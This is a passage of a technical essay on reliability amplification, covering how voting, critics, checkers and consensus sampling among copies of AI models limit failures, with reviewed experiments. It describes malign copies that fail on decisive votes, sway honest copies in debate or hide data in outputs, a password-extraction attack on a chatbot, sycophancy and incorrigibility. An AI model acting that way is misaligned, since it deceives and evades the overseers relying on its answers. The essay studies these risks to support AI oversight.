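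The agents' errors may also coincide. In the model, all members of a group cast the same vote with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently. The parameter ρ is therefore the *error correlation*, the degree to which two copies tend to be right or wrong on the same inputs.

What happens in a deep tree depends on a single number,

γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)f′(0)),

where f′(0) is the factor by which a faultless, independent majority multiplies a small lead over chance. If the number is 1 or less, accuracy declines to a coin flip as levels are added, however accurate the agents at the bottom are. If it is greater than 1, accuracy settles at the same level from any start better than chance. That level is below 100% whenever messages can be misread.

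For groups of three, f′(0) is 1.5. With independent errors the condition is 1.5γ > 1, which means that e must be below 1/6. This is von Neumann's threshold again, because in a long series of votes it makes no difference whether the noise strikes as a gate produces its output or as the next one reads it. At ρ = 0.5, votes coincide half the time and the factor drops from 1.5 to 1.25. Then γ must be above 0.8, and e below 1/10. In general, groups of three need

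e < (1 − ρ)/(2(3 − ρ)),

which is only 2.4% at ρ = 0.9.

Correlation also raises the lowest error rate that voting can reach. If 1% of messages are misread, errors are independent and the final count is perfect, the top vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, because two misreadings have to coincide. At ρ = 0.5 it is wrong 1.1% of the time, because in this model misreadings coincide whenever votes do, so one misreading is enough to make the whole group wrong.

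Liu and colleagues tested the theorem in simulations and not on language models. They simulated groups of five whose members were right 52.5% of the time, in trees of 10 and 30 levels, with γ = 0.6 and values of ρ from 0 to 0.8. Accuracy changed from growth to collapse near the predicted value of ρ, which is about 0.24. Because the simulated agents followed the theorem's assumptions by design, this is a check on the mathematics. It is not evidence that AI agents behave this way. (The same paper compares a tree with a single agent on an equal budget, which is a separate question.)

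The paper's treatment of shared errors is probably too optimistic for copies of one model. If messages are never misread, the theorem predicts perfect accuracy in a deep enough tree even at ρ = 0.5, because each level has a new chance of voting independently. The paper's formulas for numerical estimates show why this is too optimistic. In them, averaging any number of estimates at once leaves a squared error of at least ρ times that of a single estimate, while averaging them in a tree with perfect messages removes the error completely. But averaging the averages of equal-sized groups gives the overall average, so the tree can only do better because the formula assumes that agents in distant branches share fewer errors.

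If the copies share a blind spot, every branch has it. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) calls replicas of one fixed model a maximally correlated ensemble, but their errors don't always coincide because runs vary randomly.

### What carries over to AI calls

The most useful result for reliability amplification is that the threshold stays the same however large the whole computation is, even when votes can fail. The threshold depends on how reliable each vote is and how many calls are combined between votes. Aksu proves a similar threshold for AI problem-solving, with the quality of a checker in place of the quality of a gate.

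The specific values carry over less well because they depend on failures being random and occurring at a fixed rate. Von Neumann called this assumption unrealistic even for hardware, where a gate's chance of failure can depend on its inputs, history and surroundings. A malign copy could fail only on the votes that matter most.

An ordinary gate also has only two possible outputs, so it can't report that something is wrong. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) studies gates whose signals can take three values. When the third value marks an error, two-input gates can compute reliably with noise of up to 1/6 (about 16.7%), compared with about 8.9% for ordinary two-input gates. The question mark in Christiano and colleagues' shortest-path experiment had a similar role, and letting AI calls report doubt might raise their thresholds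 too. But Tan and colleagues assume that noise is equally likely to produce either wrong value, and a malign copy would rarely signal its own error.

The biggest difference between the gates and Christiano's copies is that a bit has one right value, while many of the decisions the copies vote on have no single right answer. If three gates compute the same bit and one disagrees, either that one is wrong or the other two are, and a majority gate only has to count the outputs.

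## Recognising a good answer when there is no single right one

When good answers can differ, as tram budgets do, δ depends on how well good copies recognise a good answer they did not write. With one vote per call, a ten-call round needs δ below 1/30. Christiano argued that this requires some shared sense of what a good answer looks like, and copies of roughly equal ability. In a long task, the copies must also be able to continue one another's plans.

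### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Suppose a decision has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the 100 at random. Christiano used this example to show that voting requires some form of agreement. If copies with good answers cannot agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, and no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%.

Adding copies does not help, because even in a vote among a thousand copies, each answer gets about ten votes, and the bad one is as likely as any other to come first. If there were a single good answer that each copy gave 99% of the time, a majority vote among three copies would cut the failure rate to 0.03%. One copy fails 1% of the time in both cases, but in the second case the good copies all vote for the same answer.

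Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a formal version. Their task has M possible actions (100 in Christiano's example), all but one of them good, and a model proposes each action equally often whichever one is bad. A selector may look at any number of proposals but gets no other information. To be useful, a selector comparing actions 17 and 42 must prefer 42 more than half the time if 17 is bad, and 17 more than half the time if 42 is bad. It cannot do both, because the proposals look the same in both cases and so it behaves the same way.

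The proof separates *coverage*, which is whether a good answer is among the proposals, from *identifiability*, which is whether the available evidence can distinguish it from a bad one. In the example, a single proposal gives 99% coverage, but adding more proposals never raises identifiability above zero. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as running a program, checking a proof or asking a reviewer who knows the subject. Discussion among the copies in Christiano's scheme might supply it, if a good copy can explain why its budget is sound and the others can check the explanation.

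### Turning a slight preference into a reliable choice

Once a selector has some information, repeated comparisons can amplify even a slight advantage over chance, σ. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also add critics, which review each proposal on its own before comparators choose between pairs. They assume that a critic never rejects a good proposal and rejects a bad one with probability at least β. With m critic calls per proposal and r comparisons per pair, the chance that a bad proposal survives the critics and a given good one fails to beat it is at most

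(1 − β)^m × e^(−2rσ²).

One bad proposal and two good ones make two such pairs, so δ is at most twice this value. Suppose critics catch a bad proposal half the time and comparators are right 60% of the time. Five critic calls per proposal and 101 comparisons per pair then bring δ down to 0.8%, which is low enough for ten-call rounds.

The result requires the comparator to have an advantage on every pair of good and bad proposals. If it picks one particular bad budget over a good one 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 comparisons selects the bad one about 98% of the time. A malign copy would look for such a budget. Extra critic calls can also do harm if critics sometimes reject good proposals, because each call is another chance to reject one.

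In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano attempted 500 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which scores each patch with hidden tests. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts was right on 79.0%, the most any selector could achieve. Critics and comparators running on the same small model reached 76.4%. The table compares these results with other tasks and models. The simple rule picks the patch most similar to the others on SWE-bench and the most common answer elsewhere.

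| Task and proposing model | One attempt | Simple rule | Critics and comparators | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% (comparators only) | 74.8% |
| Harder MATH problems, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| GSM-Plus arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% (comparators only) | 83.6% |
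| CommonGen sentence writing, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 73.0% | not reported |

On the repair tasks where GPT-5.4 nano produced at least one right patch, a random choice among the eight patches would have failed about 13% of the time, while the selector failed about 3%. This fourfold reduction is encouraging, but it does not measure δ, because the number of wrong patches varied by task and all of them were ordinary mistakes.

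Selection did badly when the judges' preferences had little to do with what the task required. On Gemma's patches, comparators did worse than taking the shortest patch, which solved 62.8% of the tasks. That rule is not safe either, since on patches by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B it solved 29.4%, against 53.8% for a random pick. In CommonGen, where an answer has to cover a set of required concepts, selection lowered the success rate because the comparators' preferences did not match that requirement. Better information, in the form of access to the code repository, raised one model's solve rate from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same set of patches. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, a program that checks plans and the AI judges both raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%.

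### How strict an approval vote has to be

Christiano's copies cast approval votes, so each has to judge proposals one at a time, like a critic. Suppose the two good copies always approve good proposals, and each independently approves the bad one with probability a. The bad proposal wins if both approve it, and a third of the time if only one does. Therefore

δ = a² + 2a(1 − a)/3 = (2a + a²)/3.

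For δ to be below 1/30, a good copy must approve the bad proposal less than 4.9% of the time.

The critics that Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured were far more lenient. On the MATH problems, a small critic approved 31% of wrong answers, which would put δ at 24%. On software patches, another critic approved 94% of the right patches and 96% of the wrong ones, so its approval carried almost no information. If the good copies were that lenient, the bad copy would win about 95% of votes, because its own approval would usually be the deciding one.

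Comparing answers in pairs distinguished them better than having critics score each one. With eight proposed answers per GSM-Plus problem, several tied for the critics' top score 93% of the time. Choosing by the critics' scores alone gave 62.8% accuracy, while pairwise comparison gave 75.5%. Christiano's copies might therefore do better to compare proposals directly than to approve them one by one. Unlike these critics, the copies also talk before they vote, which could make them either stricter or easier to fool.

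### Checkers that can send an answer back

In Christiano's scheme, three copies always choose one of their proposals, even if none deserves approval. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) instead lets voters reject an answer. One call generates an answer, and n independent voters judge it. If at least k approve, the system outputs the answer. Otherwise, it generates a new one and the voting repeats. Good answers do not need to match one another or even outnumber bad ones.

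If a share b of generated answers is bad, and good and bad answers pass the checkers with probabilities p_g and p_b, the share of bad answers in the output is

b·p_b / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g).

The average compute, as a multiple of that needed to generate one answer without checks, is (1 + nc) / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g), where c is the compute for one check relative to one generation.

One of their tests concerned sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to a user who is wrong. GPT-4o-mini had to find the positive p for which the roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1. The answer is 7, but a scripted user then insisted on 5, and the model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 runs. Checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence could not sway them directly. They approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones.

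With six checkers and a threshold of three approvals, a right answer passes 95% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. The formulas then predict that 15.5% of the output is wrong, at about 6.5 times the cost of one unchecked answer. Watts and Sokol measured 15.6% at 6.61 times the cost. (They give the threshold as four, but their formula would then predict 3.7%, so the reported figures fit a threshold of three.)

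The sycophancy problem has one right answer, but the second test is closer to Christiano's problem because a customer service bot had many acceptable ways to avoid revealing a password. One attack got the bot to reveal it in 11 of 50 runs. With six checkers, 32 of 1,000 accepted replies revealed it, and only one of the 137 rejections was a mistake.

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the amount of checking increases, provided the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. The condition is needed because raising n and k together gradually leaves only the answers that checkers approve most often. If the most approved answer is unsafe, more checking makes it more likely to be selected. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is enormous.

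Convincing bad answers also make checking more expensive. If all wrong answers to the maths problem were equally convincing, each tenfold reduction in failures would add 3.8 times the price of an unchecked answer. Allowing for differences in how convincing they are raises this to 9.9 times. Both estimates come from 100 sampled answers. If a very convincing wrong answer appeared once in a thousand attempts, 100 samples would miss it about nine times in ten.

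### Comparing probabilities instead of judging answers

Models that cannot recognise a bad answer may still differ in how likely they are to produce it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses these differences to combine several models, of which s are assumed to be safe. The algorithm draws an answer from a random model and computes the probability that each model would have given it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects R answers in a row, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the other models do.

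Suppose two good models choose evenly among 99 good answers, while a bad model always gives the one bad answer. With s = 2, the algorithm never accepts the bad answer, because both good models give it a probability of zero. No model has to judge whether an answer is good. Two thirds of draws come from the good models, and the algorithm accepts three quarters of those, so each attempt succeeds half the time. Ten attempts produce no answer only 0.1% of the time.

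This does not refute Christiano's argument. In his example, every copy has the same 1% chance of giving the bad answer. Because the copies' probabilities are identical, consensus sampling accepts whatever it draws and is still wrong 1% of the time. It needs models that differ from one another, such as independently developed ones, rather than many runs of a single trained model.

The models must also overlap in what they are likely to produce. Even good models may give very different probabilities to the same long text. The algorithm then mostly abstains, which leaves part of a composition of calls unanswered. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from three sources, one of which invisibly hid a credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with one attempt and never with four. The source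 that hid the number was simple and gave its own images a probability of one and all others zero.

### A bad copy that is cleverer than the others

A group of three contains a bad copy with probability about 3ε. Even if the two good copies never accept the bad copy's proposal, the bad copy can influence which of their proposals wins. Christiano therefore assumed that the copies have roughly equal abilities.

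Suppose 1% of good copies' tram budgets contain a dangerous flaw that the good copies cannot see, such as leaving out the inspection of an old bridge. A random choice between two budgets picks a flawed one 1% of the time. A cleverer bad copy that can see the flaw and tip the vote gets a flawed budget chosen whenever either budget is flawed, which is 2% of the time. If each such choice counts as a win for the bad copy, δ is 2% even though its own budget never wins. At a flaw rate of about 1.7%, δ reaches the limit of 1/30 for ten-call rounds.

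If the bad copy is no cleverer than the others, they can see the same flaws it does and choose the better budget, but they can't counter a much cleverer one. In Christiano's most extreme case, a source usually supplies a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence, and he thought that probably no scheme would work. Copies of a single trained model seem likely to be better matched than that, though his definition of ε doesn't limit how capable the adversarial policy can be.

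*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested unequal groups by placing one model with two copies of another and telling the lone model to defend a plausible wrong answer. All three answered mathematics problems independently, read each other's full responses and revised their answers. When this adversary was the weaker model, the other two abandoned right answers only 0.36 percentage points more often than in a group of three honest copies. When it was the stronger model, they did so 10.16 points more often, and 24.6 points more often in the worst pairing.

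A strong member's influence also makes it useful. After four rounds of revision, an honest GPT-OSS-120B raised the accuracy of two much weaker Qwen-7B models by 21 points compared with a group of three Qwen-7B models. When GPT-OSS-120B argued for wrong answers, the same two models ended up 6 points below that group.

However, equal ability did not make a group safe. On questions that require combining several facts, an adversarial Gemma-3-12B grouped with two honest copies made them abandon right answers 8.5 points more often after one exchange and lowered their accuracy by 9.5 points after four. A weaker adversary did little damage at first but lowered their accuracy by 4.5 points after four exchanges, so long discussions may favour the adversary. These experiments measured how often models changed their answers and did not include an approval vote. The adversary also had to defend a preset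 wrong answer, whereas a malign copy could choose the wrong answer that is hardest to refute.

Good copies seem to resist pressure better when they give the same answer. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority reached the right answer more than 97% of the time, while weaker agents tended to give in to an incorrect majority. Two good copies with different good budgets do not form such a majority, so each may be easier to persuade. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often agreed with flawed reasoning instead of challenging it.

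### Carrying on another copy's plan

Building a tram line takes many decisions, and some make sense only as part of a plan. Suppose three good copies each propose a first step. One proposes closing the east bridge as part of a plan to send traffic through a new tunnel, and the other two have different plans. The group may well pick a good first step, but only the copy that proposed it has the rest of the plan. If that copy later fails, the others cannot continue its plan or check whether its next step still fits. Christiano concluded that voting on each action in effect commits the group to one copy, so the other two no longer protect against its failure.

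A 20-step plan that depends on one copy fails 18% of the time if the copy has a 1% chance of failing at each step. If all three copies understand the plan, vote on every step and recognise good answers perfectly, it fails 0.6% of the time. Christiano's condition is that, for any private state a copy could generate (its plan, notes and reasons), the copies can jointly develop a *consensus state* that serves the same purpose. He thought it could also be enough for pairs of copies to share such a state, if the third could arbitrate when one of them fails.

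Conventional replicated computers reach the same state by starting from identical data and running the same operations in the same order. *LogAct* (2026) applies this to AI agents by recording a model's outputs in a shared log, so that another machine can rebuild the conversation history exactly. This protects against a crash, but an exact replay also restores any bad reasoning in the history.

Replicas that reason separately will not write identical notes. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that replicas keep an identical record of the evidence but may word their beliefs differently, as long as those beliefs lead to compatible actions. The system records the evidence and earlier beliefs behind each belief, so it can trace and repair whatever depended on a false one. He and Yu have tested the design only in preliminary simulations. It also needs a trusted verifier to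 decide whether two sets of beliefs are compatible, and that decision again requires recognising a good answer when there is no single right one.

They also warn of "poisoned beliefs", false beliefs that spread from one copy to the rest. In a group of three, a false assumption in the shared plan could mislead every copy at once, and their errors would no longer be independent. The copies therefore have to check the plan as carefully as each action.

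In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how well one copy of a coding agent can take over from another. They interrupted a Qwen3.6-27B agent at 181 points in 75 software repair tasks and had a fresh copy continue with different amounts of information.

| What the new copy received besides the task | Tasks solved | Median number of actions and observations |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
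| Files and full record of earlier work | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |

Short notes thus saved most of the effort that the full record saved, but the gains in tasks solved from notes were not statistically significant. The files already contained a working repair at 61 of the 181 points, which raises all four success rates. The experiment suggests that a consensus state can be fairly short. It does not test whether several copies can write one together, or what happens if a bad copy writes the notes.

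A copy may also fail to use good reasoning it receives. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) gave models partial solutions written by other models. Some already contained the right answer, but the models often rejected it and reached a wrong one. Another test inserted distracting reasoning into a model's own work. Most models recovered more than 83.5% of the time on average if the opening paragraph, which restated the problem, was left in place. Restating the problem at the top of a shared plan might help in the same way.

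Single steps can also be harder to judge than finished results. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a logic circuit whose inputs must be set so that it outputs "yes". Checking a complete setting is easy, but deciding whether one input can be set to "no" and still leave a solution is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A group that can reliably recognise a good finished plan may therefore be unable to recognise a good next step.

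One way to avoid these difficulties is to let each copy carry out its own plan to the end and then choose among the results. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) summarised what the agent did in each complete run and had a judge compare the summaries. This solved 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, 9.2 points more than the best earlier system. On long web searches, a selector trained for *TRACE* (2026) chose among complete runs and was right 78.6% of the time, 3.1 points more than a majority vote. But *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often produce a correct run among several attempts without being able to pick it out reliably.

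Choosing among complete runs also works only if the copies can make several attempts without lasting effects. A city can compare three finished plans for a tram line but cannot build all three lines to see which is best. A vote among whole runs also has the same lower failure threshold as any other vote on combined answers.

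## Questions on which the model usually fails

The calculations so far gave every question the same failure probability, ε, but real models do well on most questions and badly on some. A vote among three copies fails if two of them get the question wrong, even if all three recognise good answers perfectly. Voting can therefore increase the chance of failure on questions the model does badly on.

### Why a low average is not enough

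Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time on 98% of questions and 70% of the time on the other 2%, which might be questions about old bridges. Its average failure rate is 1.50%. A majority vote among three copies raises the average to 1.57%, whereas it would cut it to 0.07% if the model failed 1.50% of the time on every question. The vote removes nearly all failures on the easy questions, but those failures were already rare. On the hard questions, each copy is usually wrong, so the vote raises the failure rate from 70% to 78.4%.

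If a question fails with probability p, a vote of three with perfect recognition lowers its failure probability by

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is negative when p is above one half. In the example, the vote gains 0.1 percentage points on each easy question and loses 8.4 on each hard one. One hard question therefore cancels the gains on 84 easy ones, and there are only 49 easy questions for each hard one. Voting would lower the average only if hard questions made up less than about 1.2% of the total.

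Adding copies doesn't help on questions the model usually fails. The second mixture in the table shows how a small trial can mislead. In that mixture, the model fails 10% of the time on 80% of questions and 55% of the time on the other 20%. The figures assume that all wrong copies give the same wrong answer.

| Copies voting | Average failure, 98% of questions at 0.1% and 2% at 70% | Average failure, 80% of questions at 10% and 20% at 55% |
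|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 1.57% | 13.7% |
| 7 | 1.75% | 12.4% |
| 15 | 1.90% | 13.1% |
| 101 | 2.00% | 16.9% |
| No limit | 2% | 20% |

In the second mixture, a few copies are enough to answer the easy questions reliably, while the failure rate on the hard ones rises slowly as copies are added. A developer who tried three and then seven copies would conclude that more votes are better. But with enough copies, the average failure rate ends up higher than that of a single copy.

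Composition makes hard parts affect more questions. If a question has ten parts drawn at random from the first mixture, it contains at least one hard part 18% of the time. With a vote on each call, the combined answer fails 14.6% of the time, slightly more than the 14.0% without votes. A calculation based on the average failure rate would predict 0.7% with votes. Repeated cycles also make failures on the same question more consistent. If each new model imitates the voted answers, a 70% failure rate on a question rises to 78%, 88% and then 96% over three rounds of voting, even without composition.

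The theory of randomised algorithms avoids this problem through its definitions, which usually require an algorithm that can err to be right at least two thirds of the time on every input. Repeating the algorithm then makes errors as rare as the user likes. An average of two thirds over all inputs would not guarantee this.

### What ε has to measure

Christiano's definition is just as strict, because a benign policy has to be benign on every input. If a model gives a malign answer to one particular question 70% of the time, its ε is at least 70%, however rarely anyone asks that question. So ε has to cover the worst question, and a model's average score on a benchmark can be far lower. (If the failures are ordinary mistakes, the model may still count as benign, but most of its votes on that question will still be wrong.)

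Distinguishing the first mixture from a model that fails 1.5% of the time on every question requires running each test question more than once. With 1,000 questions and three runs of each, the mixture would fail all three runs on about seven questions, while the evenly unreliable model would almost certainly have no such questions. Repeated runs only find hard questions that are in the test, and an attacker can look for others.

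### A reader's objection

When Christiano republished the proposal in 2019, a reader worked through this difficulty in a long comment. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Voting needs a small failure probability on every input. On questions where the copies usually fail, it makes failure more likely.
2. Dealing with such inputs is the job of a separate procedure, security amplification, so reliability amplification must be aimed at something else.
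3. What is left is the chance that a copy becomes incorrigible, meaning that it no longer accepts correction from the people it serves. This would be a fault in its motivation and would not depend on the question. One incorrigible copy anywhere in a composition would make the whole result incorrigible.
4. Training a model to behave well in the worst case guards against the same fault. If it worked perfectly, nobody would need reliability amplification.
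5. It is unclear why a fault in motivation would appear at random, whatever the input. If the copies only ever handle inputs small enough to be safe, they should never fail at all.

The first step is right, as the mixtures show. Christiano confirmed it when asked in a shorter comment whether the scheme relies on independent results, since three identical agents would be of no use together. He also repeated that benign means benign on all inputs. The fifth step, which is the most interesting, remains unanswered. Rohin Shah, who summarised the series in the *Alignment Newsletter*, also wrote that he was confused about reliability amplification, and that this kept him from giving an opinion on security amplification.

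Christiano's post on security amplification, which aims to make bad inputs harder to find, suggests an answer. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. In meta-execution, the method Christiano proposed, each copy of the model sees only a small piece of the request, decides how to describe it to the others, and can vary its wording at random. An attacker who controls the request therefore can't be sure that any copy will read the phrase. In a computation with thousands of calls, however, some copy may still come across it by accident. For someone who sees only the original question and the final answer, this is a random failure with a small probability. Christiano hoped that reliability amplification could push that probability back towards zero.

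Random wording can turn a failure that voting makes worse into one that voting can reduce. Suppose a subquestion about bridge inspections has ten possible wordings. One makes a copy of the model fail 70% of the time, and the others cause no failures. If each copy gets its own random wording, each fails 7% of the time, and a vote of three cuts this to 1.4%. If all three share one random wording, the vote fails 7.8% of the time, because whenever one copy gets the bad wording, the other two do as well.

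Rephrasing the question only helps if the fault depends on the wording. It won't help if the copies don't know that old bridges need inspecting. Meta-execution may also be a weak basis for the plan. Christiano later added a note that it clearly could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

Random failures could have other causes too. Christiano wrote that the reliability of the people involved and the training procedure limits how low ε can go. A model trained on the work of a hundred people, one of whom is malicious, might learn to act maliciously in about 1% of its runs on any subject. That would be close to the failure his definition describes, although the model seems just as likely to learn which subjects the malicious person wrote about.

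### If worst-case training succeeds

Christiano's series *Iterated Amplification* has separate posts on worst-case performance, reliability amplification and security amplification. The reader's fourth step suggests that success in worst-case performance would make reliability amplification unnecessary.

This is true if "perfectly" means that no run ever fails on any input, because any number of calls with zero probability of failure is also safe. If training instead guaranteed only a failure rate of at most one in a billion on every input, a model at that limit, with ten calls per round and no votes, would reach a 1% failure rate after seven rounds and 63% after nine.

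Voting also makes worst-case training much easier. With perfect recognition and a vote on each call, ten-call rounds need a failure rate below 3.5% on every input. Training that achieved 1% on every input would be enough, since voting would reduce the rate from there. Reaching 1% even on inputs that an attacker chose is hard, but surely easier than reaching one in a billion.

The answer also depends on what the training compares the model with. In distillation, a model that imitated the combined system perfectly on every input would add no errors of its own, but it would keep all of that system's errors. Worst-case training therefore replaces voting only if it can also recognise and remove bad behaviour in the combined system.

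### Failures that more copies cannot remove

The objection and Christiano's answers mix several kinds of failure, which respond differently to voting and composition.

| Failure | Example | What composing N calls does | What voting among copies does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance in one call | One run in a hundred gives a malign cost estimate | Multiplies the risk by up to N | Reduces it, at best from ε to about 3ε² |
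| Tied to an input | Most runs overlook the inspection of an old bridge | Spreads it to every question with that part | Increases it if more than half of the copies fail |
| A disposition in every copy | Every run favours one contractor when it can | Adds little, because every call already has it | Nothing |

A copy with this kind of disposition may behave well in almost all tests, and the copies that vote with it will do so for the same reasons. Christiano's scheme depends on two good copies outvoting one bad one, so it fails here because that case never arises.

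Christiano's random draw of a policy also leaves open when the draw takes place. He treated a distribution over policies and a single policy that averages over it as interchangeable. If each call makes a new draw, three calls give three chances of a good policy. But the draw might happen only once, during training. Then all copies of the model are benign or all are malign, and a 1% chance of a malign model stays at 1% regardless of the number of calls and votes. Distillation trains a new model each round, so ten rounds with a 1% risk each would give a 9.6% chance that at least one goes wrong. This risk grows far more slowly than one that increases with every call, but voting among copies does not reduce it. Voting among three separately trained models might reduce it, if their training did not go wrong in the same way.

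Even a small share of fixed faults limits how much voting can reduce failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, half by chance and half on subquestions that every copy gets wrong, a vote among three copies lowers the failure rate to 0.51%, and a vote among a thousand lowers it to 0.50%. An answer composed from ten such voted answers then fails about 5% of the time. The first ten-call round lowers the failure rate only if fixed faults make up less than a tenth of failures, and even then they grow about tenfold each round until they outweigh the gains.

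### How much of the error is random

Measuring how consistent a model's errors are takes many runs of the same questions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 runs per question in most of their tests and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of single runs around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if none of its mistakes are consistent.

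When an answer is either right or wrong, the squared-error version of this measure depends only on how often the model fails. If the model fails a question with probability p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the total is p and the error-incoherence is 1 − p. A majority vote helps on a question when this number is above one half. By the same formula, the first mixture above has an overall error-incoherence of 35%, while a model with the same average failure rate that failed 1.5% of the time on each question would have 98.5%.

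Hägele and colleagues also tested the effect of combining runs. They took 320 answers by OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each option in groups of up to 32 runs. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. A group of E runs therefore has an error of about bias² + variance/E. If variance made up 60% of a single run's error, averaging three runs would remove 40% of the error, and no number of runs could remove more than 60%.

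Averaging does better here than a majority vote would. If a model leans 70% towards a wrong answer, averaging keeps the lean at 70%, but a majority vote over many samples gives the wrong answer nearly every time. Averaging also needs a set of options the model can assign probabilities to, which an open-ended task such as a tram budget doesn't have.

Some other findings are encouraging for voting. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all made less consistent errors on questions that took them longer to reason about. Such questions are usually harder, but the pattern also held among runs on the same question. On GPQA and on software repair tasks, the longer half of runs had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent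 on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If so, repetition can reduce a good part of the error on long tasks. But part of the measured variance on the multiple-choice tests came from changing the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so reruns of one fixed prompt might make the same mistakes more often. Hägele and colleagues also point out that actions in the world often cannot be undone, which makes it impractical to repeat a long task and combine the results.

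The larger gap concerns malign failures. Bias can only be measured against a known target, so most of the tests used tasks that have one. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind the tested abilities matched what developers wanted. Where an objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a capable model will pursue the wrong objective reliably. A malign disposition would be this kind of error, and science questions are unlikely to reveal it.

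### Random seeds and shared difficulties

Studies of voting often assume that errors are independent because each run uses its own random numbers. *The Six Sigma Agent* states this as its first assumption. Under this assumption, if two runs with different random seeds each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail should be p².

Runs with different seeds are independent given the question, but their errors are correlated over a set of questions if failure rates vary from question to question. The chance that both runs fail on a random question is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the rates. In the first mixture this is 0.98%, which is 44 times the 0.02% expected if errors were independent. The resulting error correlation, ρ, is 0.65, even though the runs share no randomness. The theorem on trees of agents took ρ as given, and variation in failure rates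 between questions is one way it can arise.

According to the essay *Borrowed Judgment*, programmers who worked independently were expected to make unrelated errors, but they often made them in the same places because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had predicted this in theory in 1985. Language models show the same pattern to some extent. For instance, when Meyerson and colleagues ran models on the Towers of Hanoi, errors recurred on certain individual steps.

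*The Six Sigma Agent* itself reports figures that contradict its assumption. Errors by runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.42. Varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, lowered this to 0.18, and using models from different families lowered it to about 0.08. The paper calls 0.08 well within tolerance. Its own formula for correlated errors gives a different result:

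(1 − ρ) × (error if runs were independent) + ρp.

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.08, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The paper's main claim is 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 runs. The formula gives a rate that low only if ρ is below about 0.00005. The paper gives a maximum of about 0.99 because its expression for the limit is one minus the correct value.

The formula is also too optimistic, although the paper presents it as an upper bound. It never exceeds p, so it cannot account for cases in which voting makes the average worse. For three runs on the first mixture, it gives 1.0%, but the true figure is 1.57%.

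The headline figure is not evidence for independence either. According to an appendix, the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independence. (For 13 runs that each err 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, not 3.4.) The paper acknowledges that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share. It also assumes that errors are accidental and uncoordinated, so it uses 2f + 1 runs to withstand f bad ones, whereas the classic protocols against malicious machines need 3f + 1. This assumption is the most doubtful one for malign failures.

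## What voting costs in capability under a fixed budget

Every extra run needs computing time. The *capability cost* of voting, Δ, is the capability lost in one step of reliability amplification because several copies share a budget and use part of it to argue. Δ depends on what the builder holds fixed.

### Extra calls or smaller shares

If the builder can use more calls, each of three copies does a full-sized job. The vote then takes three times as much compute as a single call, plus the discussion, but each proposal is as good as before, so Δ is zero. Counted this way, a ten-call composition with voting takes 30 calls. In iterated amplification, the builder needs the extra compute only during training, because distillation restores the model's speed before the next round.

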